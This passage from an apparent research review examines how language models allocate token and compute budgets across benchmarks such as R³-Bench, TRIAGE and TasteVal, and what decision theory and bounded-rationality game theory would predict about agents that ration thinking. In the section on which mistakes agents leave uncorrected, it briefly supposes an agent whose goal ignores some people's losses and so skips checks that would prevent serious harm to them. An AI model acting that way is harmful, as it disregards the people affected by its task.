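Telling the models to plan made them spread tokens more evenly but did not improve their priorities. With this instruction, the open models worked on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%, but the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

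Fan and colleagues also gave each question its own run with an equal share of the tokens. In five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. In 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower than they did with equal shares, by an average of 5 points. Part of that loss may come from the distraction of seeing 20 questions at once, which separate runs avoid.

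### Contests compared with a model's own solo runs

A model might do badly on an exam because it cannot solve the questions, however much computation it uses. To separate ability from allocation, *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's exam results with its results on the same problems given one at a time.

Mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning each had 50 contests. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, with difficulty judged by how much three reference models wrote when solving them. In one setting, models had no tools and a limit on output tokens. In the other, they worked as agents with a limit on actions that performed computation, such as running a program. Each model's budget was 20% or 80% of what it used on a contest without a limit.

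In the solo runs, each model attempted every problem five times at each of five budget levels. Wang and colleagues used the success rates to calculate an oracle allocation, which assigns each problem one of the five levels, or nothing, to maximize the expected number of correct answers within the contest's total budget. They measured the gap between the oracle's score and the actual contest score for six models, in each field and setting and at both budgets. The oracle scored higher in 71 of the 72 cases and tied in the other.

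The tie occurred with Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent on mathematics at the smaller budget. The table shows how far this model's score fell below the oracle's, as a percentage of the oracle's score.

| Field | No tools, 20% budget | No tools, 80% budget | Agent, 20% budget | Agent, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Programming | 68.1% | 23.0% | 37.1% | 11.0% |
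| Abstract reasoning | 40.8% | 39.2% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

The gap was smaller for agents than for models without tools in 27 of 36 comparisons across the six models. Tencent's Hy-3 was the clearest exception. At the larger budget, it solved 3.72 mathematics problems per contest without tools but only 1.56 with them, so it may have had trouble using the tools.

Models without tools again favoured the problems that came first. All six models were less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random. At the smaller budget, models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17%. Prompt length explains little of the drop in accuracy. When Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average.

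*R³-Bench* reports inconsistent counts of how often equal division did better than the models' own choices. For the six models without tools at the larger budget, the count is three in the abstract but four in the results section, which lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Ten people read all 18,000 contest transcripts and recorded why models missed problems that the oracle would have allocated budget to. At the smaller budget, four of the six models missed problems most often because they had used the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42% to 95% of their misses. At the larger budget, four models missed problems most often because they stopped after partial progress. Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they learned during a contest, while the other four models did so in 39% to 63% of runs.

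In one programming contest, an agent running a DeepSeek chat model had ten actions for six problems. It used all ten to write, repair and test a single program, which was wrong, and it never opened the other five problems. When given each problem on its own, the same model had solved four of those five with two actions each.

### Hindsight and tiny budgets

The count of 71 out of 72 is less impressive than it looks because the oracle's allocation, like Guan and colleagues' best stopping points, is chosen in hindsight. The oracle chooses after seeing the success rates, which are noisy because each is based on only five runs. If the oracle could choose freely among the budget levels, a model with a 50% chance of success on every problem at every level would show a gap of about 33% with no misallocation. The budget restricts the oracle's choices, so the actual distortion is smaller.

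The comparison with equal division has a similar flaw. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 solo runs reached the right answer within a sixth of the contest budget, so it gives credit for lucky runs, as Sun and colleagues' perfect router did. Equal division beat three or four models, but because of this flaw, the result is weak evidence that those models should have divided their budgets equally.

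Some budgets were also too small to test allocation properly. At the 20% level without tools, GPT-5.5 had 36 output tokens for six abstract reasoning problems, which is barely enough to write the answers. Wang and colleagues had switched off thinking for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because the companies don't reveal these models' reasoning. Both models therefore used few tokens even without a limit, and the 20% budget was a fifth of that.

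Claude Opus 4.8's perfect result as an agent is also easy to explain, because the model had almost nothing to allocate. Its budget for six mathematics problems was a single counted action. Reasoning in text did not count toward the budget, and the model solved an average of 4.5 problems per contest, most of them without running anything. In programming, where it had four actions at the smaller budget and 16 at the larger, it fell well short of the oracle. The small gaps in mathematics and abstract reasoning are therefore poor evidence that the model can ration its thinking.

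Experiments that changed how agents divided their budgets give better evidence of waste, because they don't rely on hindsight. Wang and colleagues tried two scheduling rules with three models at the smaller budget. One rule made the agent spend an action on every problem before spending a second on any of them. The other added a limit on rechecking an answer that had not changed. At least one rule beat the ordinary contest in six of nine cases, but if neither rule had any effect, we would still expect that in two thirds of cases by chance.

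The results in programming are much stronger, since both rules helped all three models. The table gives the average number of problems solved out of six.

| Model | Ordinary contest | Try every problem first | Also limit rechecking | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |

A rule that ignores both difficulty and progress recovered between about a quarter and two thirds of the gap. The models divided their actions badly and could have done better with the problem-solving ability they already had.

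In the other two fields, the rules sometimes lowered scores. Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48 under the first rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules work best in programming because agents can find out whether more work would help by compiling and testing a program. Budget size may matter as much. These agents had seven or eight actions in programming contests, enough to try all six problems, but only two or three in the other fields. With so few actions, the first rule could do little except forbid a second action on the same problem.

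*R³-Bench* also reports that general capability does not predict how well a model allocates its budget. It compares the gaps with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, and none of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. But the comparison covers only five models, so few that even a correlation of −0.9 was not significant. At the larger budgets, five of the six correlations were negative, meaning that more capable models tended to have smaller gaps. The data are too limited to support a link or rule one out, and they include no models released since the summer.

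### Do models know what their thinking costs?

To divide a budget well, an agent needs to know roughly how many tokens each task will take and how many it has left. In the exams and in the contests without tools, models were given the total at the start but no running count. Some of the neglect of later questions could therefore come from models losing track of how many tokens they had used, even if they would have divided the budget well with a running count.

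There is direct evidence that models misjudge their own token use. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models, including half of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model saw a set of about 30 problems and got a budget equal to half the tokens it had used to attempt them all. It had to commit to a plan for which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. *TRIAGE* then scored the plan against the model's recorded answers and token counts, on a scale where 0 matched a random order and 1 matched an oracle.

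The average score was 0.10 when the token figures in the plan were advisory. It fell to −0.60 when they were binding, so that a problem earned nothing if its allocation was too small. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta then replaced each model's token figures but kept its choice and order of problems. Allocating each problem its recorded token use plus 20% recovered 89% of the lost score. Giving every chosen problem an equal share of the budget recovered 57%, so the models would have scored higher with an equal split than with their own estimates.

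The figure of −0.60 exaggerates the failure somewhat. The random plans that define zero are scored using only the computation recorded for each problem and never cut off an answer, so their scoring is more lenient than that of plans with binding limits. A real model that knew its limit might also shorten its reasoning to fit. Neither objection explains why dividing the budget equally did better than using the models' own figures, since the same scoring rule applied to both. The errors also persisted in sets made up entirely of problems a model had already answered correctly, where plans with binding limits scored below zero in 66 of 71 cases.

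Models may divide a budget poorly even when they can see how much remains. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran programming contests between agents built on 2025 models. The agents saw their remaining credit every turn and used it for tokens, hints and tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and came first in all four contests, ahead of GPT-5-Codex, which attempted only those it was confident of solving. The rules favoured attempting many problems, because wrong submissions used no credit and counted only in ties, so GPT-5-Codex seems to have stayed cautious when caution had little value. It scored 29 points in one run, while the leading agents averaged about 15. Zhou, Shi and colleagues take this as proof that strategy held it back, although the best of many runs also reflects luck.

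Poor estimates of token use may be easier to fix than poor judgement of value. A harness can count tokens, record what similar tasks have used, and pass both figures to the model or to an allocator like CLEAR. Training can also help. Zhao and colleagues' small model learned to skip problems it was likely to fail.

### Spending GPU time on one research problem

Models look much better at rationing a budget when they can learn as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them on a single GPU, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 GPU-hours.

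For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt on each problem and asked how much GPU time a model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient by this measure, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which don't reflect how quickly a model reached them, have improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months.

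Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on both *TasteVal* and *R³-Bench*. On *TasteVal* its efficiency was 0.84 times that of the best expert attempts, which is not a statistically significant difference. One reason it did better there than in the *R³-Bench* contests is that its thinking was set to maximum, whereas in the contests it was switched off. In *TasteVal* the model also sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so a poor initial estimate does less damage. All the experiments serve one goal, and there is no list of questions whose order it might follow. Most importantly, the model's own tokens don't count towards the budget, so it can think for a long time about how to use the GPU.

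Choosing experiments well depends partly on predicting their results, because an experiment with a predictable outcome is not worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn had models use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The trend in the models' errors had fallen about halfway from the error of repeating the last score to the lowest error that random variation allows.

The models were still weak at deciding when to continue. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily pursue a lucky result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Clear feedback also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to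 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

Using GPU time efficiently is also different from minimising the total cost. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with the GPU, although the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for the GPU, a run that uses all 40 hours costs at least $100. The estimated gain in efficiency would save about $28, while a 53% increase in the total cost would add at least $53. The extra thinking would therefore lose money at that price, but it could be worthwhile for a laboratory whose GPUs are fully booked, where an extra hour may be worth several times as much.

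## What decision theory could predict about agents that spend computation well

Current models allocate computation poorly. If the forecast comes true and later agents allocate it almost as well as possible, an observer could predict a good deal about them without knowing how they work inside, because decision theory would apply to their thinking as well as their actions. Some of the predictions are unexpected, such as that these agents would ignore relevant evidence, leave some serious mistakes uncorrected, and sometimes cooperate where ordinary game theory rules it out.

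### How long they would think and which mistakes they would leave

Suppose an agent chooses plan 1 when success is worth V₁ and plan 2 when success is worth V₂. The plans succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and cost K₁ and K₂. If both choices are optimal, then

V₁p₁ − K₁ ≥ V₁p₂ − K₂ and V₂p₂ − K₂ ≥ V₂p₁ − K₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

(V₁ − V₂)(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0.

Higher stakes therefore never lower an optimal agent's chance of success, whatever the shape of its success curve. By similar reasoning, a higher price per token never makes the agent use more tokens.

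An optimal agent would also stop thinking when further thought could not change its choice, and on average it would spend no more on thinking than the most it could gain. If two suppliers' bills will differ by at most 30 cents, finding out which is cheaper is worth at most 30 cents. By Hay and colleagues' bound, an optimal agent that pays $10 per million tokens would use at most 30,000 tokens on average to compare them, however complicated the contracts are.

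An agent that spends computation well would still make mistakes where checking costs more than it saves. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability e, the mistake does D dollars of damage, and a check that costs c dollars would always catch it. The agent should check if e × D is greater than c. A 500-token check costs half a cent, so a step that fails 1% of the time is worth checking only if the mistake would cost more than 50 cents.

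Most remaining mistakes would do little damage, but a few could do a lot. If a step fails once in a million times, the agent should skip a half-cent check unless the damage from a failure would exceed $5,000. A user who finds a $4,000 mistake therefore can't conclude that the agent was careless. This calculation also counts only damage that matters to the agent's goal. If the goal ignores some people's losses, the agent may skip checks that could prevent serious harm to them.

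Agents that spend computation well could also look biased. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes an agent that must guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1 and loses some utility for each piece of evidence it reads. Eventually the benefit of reading another piece is smaller than this loss, so the agent stops reading and ignores any later evidence.

For example, suppose a right guess earns $1, each report points to the right answer 70% of the time, and reading a report costs 2 cents, the price of 2,000 tokens. The best rule is to read until one answer leads by three reports, when it is 93% likely to be right. Waiting for a lead of four would raise this to 97%, but it would take nearly three more reports on average, which would cost about 6 cents and add only 4 cents to expected earnings.

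Two such agents can disagree even when given the same six reports, two that point to 1 followed by four that point to 0. An agent that has already read a report for 1 reaches a lead of three after two more reports and answers 1. An agent that has already read a report for 0 needs all six to reach the same lead for 0, and answers 0. Both are 93% confident and have followed the best policy. An observer could predict this disagreement from how much computation it takes to read a report. Arbital's argument that optimised agents appear coherent is compatible with the disagreement, because removing it would take more computation than the improvement is worth.

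Halpern and Pass explain people's preference for what they already have in a similar way. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newcomers did. Someone fairly happy with their plan may reasonably decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the effort. An optimal agent might keep using a familiar software library for the same reason, even if an identical agent starting from scratch would pick another.

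### When expected utility would predict the choice

Ordinary decision theory assumes that an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much calculation it takes to find it. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use a bet to illustrate the problem with this assumption. A player sees a random odd number of a given length and can either say whether it is prime or play safe. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and playing safe earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If working it out costs more than $1, playing safe is better, and Halpern and Pass expect most people to do so when the number is long.

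An optimal agent would also consider guessing. If it is right with probability q, guessing beats playing safe when

2q − 1,000(1 − q) > 1,

which requires q to be above about 99.9%. About one in 35 odd numbers with 100 binary digits is prime, so answering "composite" without checking would lose about $27 on average. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,000 is prime, and a blind answer of "composite" beats playing safe. At 5,000 digits, it earns about $1.42 on average and loses $1,000 about once in 1,700 bets. Testing the number is then worthwhile only if the test costs less than 58 cents.

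The best choice therefore depends on the machine and the stakes. A person with a pencil should play safe on a 100-digit number, while an agent that can run code should test it, because fast methods cost far less than a dollar. If every payoff in the bet were a thousandth as large, even a one-cent test of the number would not be worth running.

Expected utility theory would predict an optimal agent's choices well when they are important and easy to work out, such as whether to back up a database before deleting it. It would predict poorly when choices are trivial, because the agent may take the first acceptable option, or intractable, because finding the best action would take too much computation. A theory that also accounts for the computation used could still predict roughly when the agent will give up, though not which move it will make in a difficult chess position.

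### Games in which randomising costs something

Accounting for computation can have a larger effect on predictions about strategic behavior. In Halpern and Pass's framework, players choose programs instead of actions, and their payoffs depend on both what they do and how much computation their programs use. A Nash equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could gain by switching to another. The players know how much computation each program uses, and searching for the best one doesn't reduce their payoffs. The framework avoids the regress of thinking about how long to think by assuming that players have already learned from experience which program to use.

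Suppose players of rock-paper-scissors gain 1 point for a win, lose 1 for a loss and get nothing for a draw. The only ordinary equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Now suppose players also lose 1 point for running a program that always makes the same move, and 2 points for running one that randomises. Then no pair of programs is an equilibrium. A player who randomises can gain at least a point by switching to the best single move against the same opponent, because randomising cannot earn more than that move on average. If both players use fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to a winning move.

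This problem matters less when the penalty for randomising is small. If the penalty is only 0.001 points more than for a fixed move, two players who randomise evenly can each gain at most 0.001 by switching. It may then still be a good prediction that both will randomise evenly, because a player might not bother to change programs for so little. Halpern and Pass suggest using such near-equilibria as a guide when no exact equilibrium exists. They also attribute the lack of an equilibrium to the penalty for randomising, and identify conditions under which removing that penalty guarantees one.

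A player needs to be only random enough that predicting their moves isn't worth the effort. Professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be truly random. Halpern and Pass suggest that randomising better would take some of the server's concentration, and that exploiting the pattern would take some of the receiver's. Suppose a receiver could guess 51% of serves correctly, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong guess. This would gain 20 points over 1,000 serves, so the receiver should not try if the effort of analysis would lose them more than 20 points. If analysis took less effort, an optimal server would have to randomise better.

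### Cooperation when counting rounds costs something

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. Even if the game is repeated a known number of times, both players should defect in every round. They should defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

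A program called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when the other player can no longer retaliate. But this requires keeping count of the rounds. Suppose we subtract 0.25 from the total payoff of any program that uses memory. Tit for tat loses nothing, because it receives the other player's last move as an input. Suppose also that the payoff in round m is multiplied by 0.9^m, so later rounds matter less.

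| Rounds | Value of cooperating throughout | Gain from defecting only in the last round | Worth paying 0.25 to count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 19 | 23.4 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 20 | 23.7 | 0.24 | No |
| 50 | 26.9 | 0.01 | No |

In games of 20 or more rounds, a player facing tit for tat can do no better than play tit for tat too. Defecting early does not help, because the other player retaliates. In a 20-round game, defecting in round 10 gains 0.70 but loses at least 1.88 in round 11. Two players who use tit for tat each earn 23.7 in total, while two who always defect each lose the same amount. A charge for memory of about 1% of the value of cooperating is enough to make cooperation stable. In general, Halpern and Pass prove that tit for tat is an equilibrium in games of more than two rounds if the charge for memory is at least 2δ^N, where N is the number of rounds and δ,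 which must be between 0.5 and 1, is the factor by which payoffs shrink each round.

Counting may cost a language model very little. If the payoffs are in dollars and keeping count takes one token per round at $10 per million, tit for tat becomes an equilibrium only when the game lasts at least 75 rounds. Halpern and Pass propose testing whether people find it hard to remember the round by showing them a counter of the rounds remaining. Players who can see the counter no longer have to keep count, so the usual argument for defecting applies again. A harness that displayed the round number could therefore end cooperation between two optimal agents.

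Even without a counter, the agents might not cooperate. Always defecting also needs no memory, and it is still the best reply to a player who always defects. An observer who knew that both agents spend computation optimally therefore could not predict from that alone which equilibrium they will reach.

Earlier researchers limited players' memory instead of reducing payoffs for its use. They modelled players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Neyman restates his 1985 theorem in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any positive whole number k, if a game of T rounds is long enough and each player's automaton has between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation.

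The limit on each player's number of states can be far above the T states needed to count the rounds. Cooperation survives because the equilibrium also requires players to remember a sequence of random moves, which takes up states they could otherwise use to count. If the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the limit no longer matters and the original equilibria return. Halpern and Pass find this a less satisfying explanation of human cooperation than their own because it relies on large automata and complex strategies. Russell and Subramanian describe Neyman's theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality with a limit on memory rather than speed.

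Saving computation can also undermine cooperation. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game that never ends, in which players with unlimited computation can cooperate indefinitely. His players choose automata first by average payoff, and prefer the one with fewer states when two earn the same.

By this measure tit for tat is more complex than always cooperating, because it needs one state for cooperating and another for defecting. When both players use it, neither ever reaches the defecting state, so each can drop that state without lowering its payoff. The simplified automaton always cooperates, so the other player can exploit it.

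In Rubinstein's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. The players cannot sustain 2 each, but they can take turns exploiting each other for an average of 1 each, because the threat then relies only on states they use anyway. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

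To predict whether agents that limit their computation will cooperate, we therefore also need to know which takes more computation, counting the rounds or keeping an unused threat ready.

### What a predictor would have to know

To predict an optimal agent, an observer needs to know its machine, the price of computation, its goal and the environments for which its program is optimal. Rough estimates are sometimes good enough. In the worked example, success is worth $1 and the agent uses about 7,600 tokens. An observer who believes success is worth $10 will predict 12,200 tokens, about 60% too many, but will predict a 90% chance of success, which is only about two percentage points too high. Underestimating the value causes larger errors in the predicted success rate. An observer who believes success is worth 10 cents will predict a success rate of 70%, and one who believes it is worth one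 cent will predict that the agent won't try at all. In games, a small error, such as assuming 20 rounds instead of 19, can reverse the prediction.

Predicting how a game will be played also requires knowing how much effort thinking takes for the other players and what each player believes about the rest. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) model how many steps of "they think that I think" a person works through. The number depends on the person's payoffs and the mental effort involved, and the model treats it separately from the person's beliefs about how far an opponent can reason. An agent that could reason ten steps ahead might act on only two because it expects its opponent to stop after one.

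The environments matter because bounded optimality depends on average performance across them. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that the best program for testing a single number known to be prime simply prints "prime", which is correct and takes almost no computation. Calculation becomes useful only when the program must handle many numbers. The optimal program for a single case is therefore a poor guide to how a general agent will approach that case.

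Average results are also weak evidence about rare tasks. Suppose every task is worth at most $1 and an agent's average result is within a tenth of a cent of the best possible. The agent could still fail every time on a kind of task that makes up one in 1,000 of its training tasks. A kind of task that never occurs in training has no effect on the average. Two programs could both be optimal for the training tasks but respond differently to an unfamiliar one, with one asking for help and the other guessing. Predicting how an agent will handle an unfamiliar task requires evidence about how it generalises, which optimality on the training tasks does not provide.

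An agent can also change its own environment. Russell and Subramanian note that their results about learning assume a stable distribution of tasks, although an agent's learning may affect which tasks it faces later. For example, users may bring harder problems to a model once it handles easy ones well, so a program that was optimal for the old mix of problems may use too little computation on the new one.

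### Could a suitable cost explain any behaviour?

Halpern and Pass acknowledge the objection that any strategy a computer can carry out is optimal if every other program is penalized heavily enough. A model that writes 50,000 tokens about a simple sum would be optimal if the penalty for switching to a shorter method were large enough. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be inferior because changing takes effort. That is a reason to include a penalty for switching, but unless someone can measure it separately, the theory still doesn't rule out any such strategy.

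An agent's behaviour can show that it isn't spending computation optimally even when nobody knows the costs, provided that a given plan costs the same at different stakes. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of tasks when success is worth $1, but only 70% of them when success is worth $10. Then (10 − 1) × (0.7 − 0.8) is −0.9, which violates the earlier inequality. Since the costs cancelled out of that inequality, no choice of costs can make both results optimal.

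*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) develops a general test of this kind with two conditions. People must choose the best action given the information they have gathered, and they must not be able to do better overall by swapping their ways of gathering information between problems. According to *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021), these conditions are both necessary and sufficient, so any set of choices that passes can be explained by some cost function. In simple experiments, Caplin and Dean found that people's choices passed. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) derives the properties reasoning must have for the decision to stop to be represented as a comparison of costs and benefits.

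Such tests are still easy to pass. A model whose behavior did not depend on the stakes, as was nearly the case in Fan and colleagues' exams, would have p₁ equal to p₂ and so would satisfy the inequality. That behavior would be optimal under some cost function, such as one that rises very steeply after a certain number of tokens.

AI systems allow a stricter test because researchers can directly measure many of the resources these systems use. Psychologists usually have to infer mental effort from the choices it is supposed to explain, but anyone with access to an AI system's records can count its tokens, time its programs and look up the price. On the success curve in the worked example, a tenfold increase in the value of success should lead a model to use about 4,600 more tokens. If it uses no more, it is not spending optimally for a user who pays by the token, and researchers cannot explain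 the result away by assuming some other cost, because the user's bill is known.

This answers the objection if the question is whether the agent serves its user well. It only partly answers it if the question is what the agent will do, because training may have taught the agent a different token price from the billed one. Suppose a model uses 10,000 tokens on the standard $1 task. An optimal agent would do the same if tokens cost about $3 per million instead of $10. That price is a guess fitted to one observation, but it can be tested on the harder task, where 4,000 replaces 2,000 in the curve. At that price, the model should use about 17,200 tokens. If it does, the learned price is useful for forecasting even though it differs from the billed one. If the model uses 10,000 tokens again, the implied price on the harder task is about $18 per million, and no single price explains both results.

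A defender could then propose that the model has learned a separate penalty on computation for each kind of task. This has some basis, since some of the training methods described earlier penalise tokens more heavily on some questions than on others. But if the only evidence for each penalty is the behaviour it explains, the original objection applies again. A developer could avoid this by calculating the penalties from training records and using them to predict the model's behaviour on new tasks. Outsiders usually lack those records, and even the developer would have to check that the model had learned the penalties that the reward applied.

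If a provider halves its token price overnight, the model's parameters stay the same, and so does the weight it has learned to give to token use. The model will think longer only if its instructions signal the change and training has taught it to respond. Otherwise, the prediction that cheaper tokens lead to more thinking applies to users who choose effort settings and developers who train the next model.

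## How to predict agents whose thinking follows habit

If later agents keep habits like those of current models, how long they think would depend mainly on their training history, effort setting, harness and the order of material in the prompt, and only slightly on the value of success or the price of tokens. Decision theory would then predict their thinking poorly. But habits can be regular, and an observer can learn regular habits by measuring them.

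### Measuring a habit

An observer can predict an optimal agent's token use t from the value of success V, the token price P and the success curve. For a habitual agent, the observer needs a different function:

t = h(x, s) + random variation.

Here x is what the agent can see of the task, such as its type, its wording and its place in the prompt. The setting s is the model version, effort level and harness. V and P do not appear. The observer estimates h by running the agent many times in each setting and recording how many tokens it uses and how often it succeeds. Plotting success against tokens gives a response curve for each setting.

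Suppose an agent habitually uses 10,000 tokens on the task in the worked example. If the price falls to $1 per million tokens, the optimum becomes 12,200, but the agent will still use 10,000 and succeed almost as often as an optimal agent. If success becomes worth only 2 cents, the optimum is zero, but the agent will still use 10,000.

Which model an agent uses is one of the most useful things to record. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models released in 2025 four times on each of 500 software repairs. The models' ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 tasks that all of them solved as on the 100 that none solved. Human experts' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to token use (rank correlation 0.32). The models' forecasts of their own token use were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. A forecast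 should give a range, because repeated runs of the same task varied widely. The most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting program built from 11,712 recorded runs by six models. Each call reprocesses the agent's history, so a step that adds g tokens to the history adds n × g input tokens over the n calls that follow. For example, opening a 5,000-token file before 20 further calls adds 100,000 input tokens. The program estimates the number of calls and the growth of the history separately, then combines the estimates.

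Before a run began, the program's average error was about 2% larger than the best rival method's. Once calls had finished and the program could update its forecast, its error was 28% smaller. Its starting ranges were meant to contain the final total 90% of the time. On repeated runs of the same tasks, they did so 82% of the time, compared with only 53% for the ranges the models gave for themselves.

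A response curve should be based on the number of tokens an agent generates, which can differ greatly from the number a user allows. Kraishan (*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, 2026) requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens through a service that passes requests to several providers. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens at all three limits because the service converted them into effort levels. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit on 79% of calls. The observer also needs the whole curve, since *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the ranking of models changes with the token budget.

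### Where the measurements stop applying

Records from one kind of task may be of little help in predicting another. When Ouyang and colleagues applied their program to a kind of task missing from its records, its error was 31% larger than that of the models' own forecasts at the start of a call, and 47% larger for the rest of a task. After the program learned from 20 examples of the new kind, its error was 18% and 15% smaller than theirs, respectively. A company can easily collect 20 examples of a routine task, but not of a task that occurs only once.

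When the price changes, the observer has to predict how people will change their effort settings and the tasks they give the model, then use the curve for the new setting. Stating a token budget in the prompt may have little effect unless the model has been trained to respond to one.

Retraining can change how a model's accuracy depends on its token limit. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small open models on mathematics problems, capping the length of each attempt and giving no reward to attempts that reached the cap without an answer. One model, trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, was 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the original on AIME when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points less accurate when both had 64,000. At the higher limit, the original used about 27,300 tokens on average and the retrained model 5,000. Someone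 who compared the two only at 4,000 tokens would have picked the wrong model for long problems.

The habit carried over to science questions and programming, which this training did not include. The table compares the original model with a version trained under a cap of about 8,000 tokens, with both allowed to use about 64,000 in the comparison. The last column shows how much a right answer must be worth before the lost accuracy outweighs the saving, with tokens priced at $10 per million.

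| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens before | Tokens after | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | −24.6 | 27,300 | 6,200 | $0.86 |
| Science (GPQA) | −2.2 | 11,200 | 4,600 | $3.00 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −1.0 | 38,300 | 8,300 | $30 |

The same habit can thus be a good tradeoff on one kind of task and a bad one on another. On AIME, a user could not undo it by making the model think longer. When Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the 4,000-token model's answers and prompted it to continue, it used about 2,600 more tokens per problem but was no more accurate.

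Knowing how often the cap interrupted attempts during training, and what happened to the interrupted ones, could have helped an observer foresee this. GRPO's division by length was not responsible, since removing it made almost no difference. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained the model to imitate two sets of its own correct solutions, all under about 4,000 tokens. Training on solutions that had ended naturally left its accuracy at the 64,000-token limit slightly above the original model's, while training on solutions that the researchers had cut short by forcing an answer lowered it by 38 points. An observer who knew only that both sets were short could not have predicted the difference. These results come from small models, so the size of the effect in leading models is uncertain.

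### Does more thinking make choices more coherent?

Longer thinking might make an agent's choices fit decision theory better even if habit determines how long it thinks. The best evidence comes from simple gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between pairs of uncertain payoffs. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises its expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models. The reasoning models' choices hardly changed with the order of the options or with whether they were described as gains or losses.

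Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning caused much of this difference. But Ge and colleagues compared kinds of model rather than amounts of thinking, and all their gambles came from three basic pairs in which simple arithmetic was enough to choose between the options.

Kraishan varied the amount of thinking on less mathematical decisions. Seven models answered 30 questions about management, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a known human bias. Models that thought more were not reliably less biased. The only bias that clearly appeared in the same direction as in humans was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Telling models to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five relevant questions, though five are too few to be sure of the effect (p = 0.057).

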